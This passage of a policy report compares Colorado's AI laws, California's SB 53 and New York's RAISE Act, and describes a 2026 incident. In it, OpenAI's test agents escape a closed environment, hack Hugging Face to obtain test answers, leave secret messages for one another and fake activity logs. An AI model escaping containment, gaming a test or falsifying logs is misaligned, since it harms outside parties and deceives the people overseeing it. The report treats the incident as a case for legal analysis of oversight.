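Lawmakers failed to agree on changes to the AI law in the regular session of 2025. In August, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, and put the law on the agenda, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Compromise talks collapsed, and Rodriguez agreed instead to delay the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. KUNC (2025), a Colorado public radio station, reported that the session could not end until lawmakers had settled the AI question. Senator Julie Gonzales said that all 35 senators had felt "the stunning brunt of AI leverage", referring to the lobbying.

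The new date didn't hold either. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit against the act continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Rodriguez introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

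The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes the duty of reasonable care against discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes, yearly impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. It also drops legal services from the list of covered decisions and removes the general rule that companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI. A report on ArcaMax, a news syndication site, called the new law a "weakening" of the old one.

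The replacement keeps most of the affected person's rights. Deployers must still give notice that they use such a system. After an adverse decision, they have 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must be able to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the system's output. But deployers need to offer a review only where it is "commercially reasonable", a looser condition than technical feasibility. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give companies 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

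The new law is stricter in some respects. It has no exemption for small employers, and it voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's unlawful discrimination. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

The new duties, and the repeal of the old ones, take effect on 1 January 2027. The old act's start date was six months earlier, but the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it in the summer of 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Colorado therefore had the country's best-known AI law for more than two years without enforcing its main duties. Connecticut passed its own AI law, with separate rules for several uses, on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026).

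### Two cases

Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees uses a small, cheap model to rank job applicants, and the model gives older people lower scores. SB 1047 would not have applied, because the model is far below the bill's thresholds and unfair hiring is not a critical harm. Colorado's 2024 act would have required the company to check the system for discrimination before using it to reject anyone, and every year after that. The 2026 law doesn't require this check. The company must tell applicants about the system and explain a rejection, and a rejected applicant can ask for a human review or sue under existing discrimination law. That protects people who notice a problem, but one rejected applicant can rarely see that a system is giving a whole group lower scores.

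Someone could use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, to help make a biological weapon. SB 1047 would have required the developer to test for this danger before release, add safeguards, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Neither Colorado law requires any of that, because the model isn't making a decision about anyone's job, loan or home. The only relevant rule in the 2024 act required the company to tell users they were talking to an AI, unless that was obvious.

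A law on uses could forbid making weapons with AI, but making a biological weapon is already a crime, and an AI law is unlikely to deter someone prepared to commit it. The developer can act earlier. In hiring, much depends on the employer, who chooses the data, the cut-off score and how far to trust the ranking. So each approach puts its duties on a company that can do something about the harm.

Neither SB 1047 nor Colorado's laws would cover Newsom's example of a dangerous small model, such as a cheap model trained on virus data that helps someone make a biological weapon. The model would be too small for SB 1047, and Colorado's laws don't cover that use. A law that did cover it would have to require testing small models for dangerous abilities, which is still regulating models. Newsom's argument about small models therefore doesn't support his argument for considering how models are used.

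SB 1047 and the Colorado AI Act address different problems, and a state could pass both kinds of law. Calling both "AI safety bills" obscures that difference. Colorado's legislature more accurately called its 2024 act "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence". If a state had both kinds of law and an employer used a frontier model to rank job applicants, the model's developer would have to test it for catastrophic dangers, and the employer would have to answer for how it treated the applicants.

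## SB 53 and the RAISE Act, laws built on disclosure

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require the developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Neither law, in its final form, bans a developer from releasing a model it has found to be dangerous.

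### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford scientist who had criticised SB 1047. The group's final June 2025 report emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report perhaps gave Scott Wiener "the green light" to expand SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the publication duties in July.

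The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 before the July rewrite, so that vote doesn't show what senators thought of the new duties. The harder bargaining took place in the Assembly. Politico covered California's 2025 session mainly in its subscriber newsletter, California Decoded, so the fullest free account of that bargaining is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It lists what lawmakers gave up "to address opposition concerns" after the committee approved the bill 10–0. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of their internal use of models confidential. The committee's staff called the result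 "very light-touch".

Even so, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Three other business groups, including the state chamber of commerce, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking the state to treat companies as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. The final law does this only for incident reports under federal rules that the state finds at least as strict as its own.

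Anthropic, which had said only that SB 1047's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, supported SB 53 outright. The new bill left out what Anthropic had disliked most in 2024, including a new state regulator and lawsuits over negligence before any disaster. Anthropic already published the kind of safety policy the bill required, so it would have to change little to comply. In its September endorsement, it argued that without such a law, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It still preferred a federal law but did not expect AI development to pause until one passed. These reasons are consistent with self-interest, since a company that already discloses its practices gains when its rivals have to do the same.

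### What SB 53 requires

*SB 53* (2025), the enacted text as reproduced by the legislative tracking site GovBuddy, covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Unlike SB 1047, it has no cost threshold for models. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous year. A new laboratory could therefore raise billions from investors and train one of the world's most capable models without taking on those duties, as long as its revenue stayed below the threshold.

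A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller developers of frontier models need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

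The law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has written, but doesn't set a safety standard for that framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had failed to do even this with one of its coding models. In September, the group accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments the company had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). These are allegations, but they show how the law is meant to work, by letting the attorney general enforce a company's own promises.

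SB 53 also lets a company change its promises, including by weakening or dropping them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That gives it some incentive to promise less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a 2026 safety index in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

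"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

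Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that results in death or injury
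- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to produce such behaviour

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The rules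 don't cover an engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job, although California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation of SB 53.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation was at least ten times as high. SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirements that developers be able to shut a model down, hire auditors, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

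### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when SB 53 was still mainly a whistleblower bill. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was closer to SB 1047. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, so it would have covered a well-funded lab with no revenue. It also covered some cheaper models trained on the output of larger ones. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the bill did not require audits or the ability to shut models down, and it had no whistleblower section.

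Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act. Legislators refused at first, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that they then won some changes to her version. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it the following year, as New York governors often do. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

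The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amends the RAISE Act by repealing the June text and copying most of SB 53's definitions and publication duties, often word for word.

| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
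| Scale of harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

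New York's law is still stricter than California's in a few ways. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to extend reporting. Large developers must pay for the New York office and register with it every two years, naming their major owners. In May 2026, Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would add outside verification.

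### One theft under both laws

Suppose a large developer learns that criminals have copied the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody has been hurt yet.

SB 53 doesn't require a report, because it counts the theft of a model as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, since it covers only critical safety incidents. The amended RAISE Act has the same gap because it uses the same definition. The RAISE Act as passed would have required a report by Thursday morning if the theft itself was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had a similar rule.

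If the thieves then used the model and injured someone, both laws would require a report. The developer would have to notify New York within 72 hours of reasonably believing that such an incident had occurred, while California might not hear for 15 days. So the faster deadline, which Gounardes presented in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* as one of New York's main improvements, helps only after a reportable incident, which in most cases means after people have been hurt.

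### Congress, the White House and campaign money

While the states were bargaining, the industry's allies in Washington tried to stop them from legislating. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. An attempt to block state laws through the defence bill also failed, and President Trump then signed his December order against state AI laws. About a week later, Hochul signed the RAISE Act and wrote on X, "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI."

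By then, companies and investors were also spending on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were major backers of Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million that opposed strict state rules. In November 2025 it chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Meta set up its own committee for state elections in California. Gounardes's office called the opposition to the RAISE Act from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists "ferocious".

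Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York. All three laws define a critical safety incident identically. This weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, although New York's separate deadline and registration still add some work for companies. It also means that a flaw in the definition is now law in three states.

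### The Hugging Face incident

The definition had its first serious test in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing how well its models could hack in a closed environment, with some safety filters switched off. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

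On 10 August, an Office of Emergency Services official told an Assembly hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cited Politico for the same point.

The state's reading is defensible but not obvious. Arnold and Llerena explained in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that nobody had been injured and the financial damage was limited, so the incident could qualify only as a model's deception of its developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion.

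In July, they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later that summer, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups that OpenAI let investigate, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings, published after the hearing, make deception much easier to show. The remaining question is whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It involved an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from control, both part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena's larger objection is that officials often can't judge such questions without the information a report would give them.

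Wiener told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047." He is probably right, because SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both counted a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour and the critical failure of controls as possible safety incidents. The state would still have had to show that the risk of critical harm had increased, but that is easier than having to show deception as well.

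It is much less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, argued that mandatory audits and other duties could have helped prevent such losses of control. Auditors would at least have had a legal right to examine OpenAI's compliance, whereas METR and Redwood had only the access that OpenAI offered. Their investigation covered 18 days, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. But SB 1047's audits would not have begun until 2026.

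Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The attorney general announced an investigation into the hack. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that they didn't regret it, and Khanna again called for federal regulation. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked in August for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

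### Newsom's order and Wiener's election

On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order on independent oversight of AI companies and a possible "kill switch" for frontier models. Five days later, his announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), named four advisers to help with the recommendations the order requires, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. Proposals "under consideration" include placing independent verifiers inside AI companies and requiring the companies to develop a shutdown mechanism.

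So the order does not yet require any developer to have an auditor or a kill switch. SB 1047 would have required both. Newsom vetoed that bill, though his veto message did not specifically reject either idea. His spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires a state department to recommend changes each year to the definitions of covered models and developers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face case.

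Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November 2026 with the backing of Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The group gave more than $3 million in support, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). In October, Mission Local's *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (2026) noted that this could exceed all the money going to his rival Connie Chan's campaign, excluding independent groups' spending.

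Wiener rejected the criticism of this money. According to Newsroom America, he said the group supported him because he was the first American lawmaker to propose AI rules and get them enacted. That claim is too broad, since Colorado passed its AI law in 2024, though he was the first to get a law on frontier models enacted. His record makes the support easy to explain without any bargain, because he introduced SB 1047 long before the donation and without Anthropic's backing. Critics can still object that a company spent heavily to elect the legislator who wrote the law that regulates it.

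Wiener opposes broad federal preemption of state AI laws. He wants a strong federal regulator, whistleblower protections, mandatory testing and audits, and a kill switch, so his federal programme includes much of what California dropped after 2024. In *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* (2026), Mission Local wrote that the new Democratic majority looked ready to regulate AI but doubted how much influence a first-term member would have. Wiener was "cautiously optimistic" about Congress.
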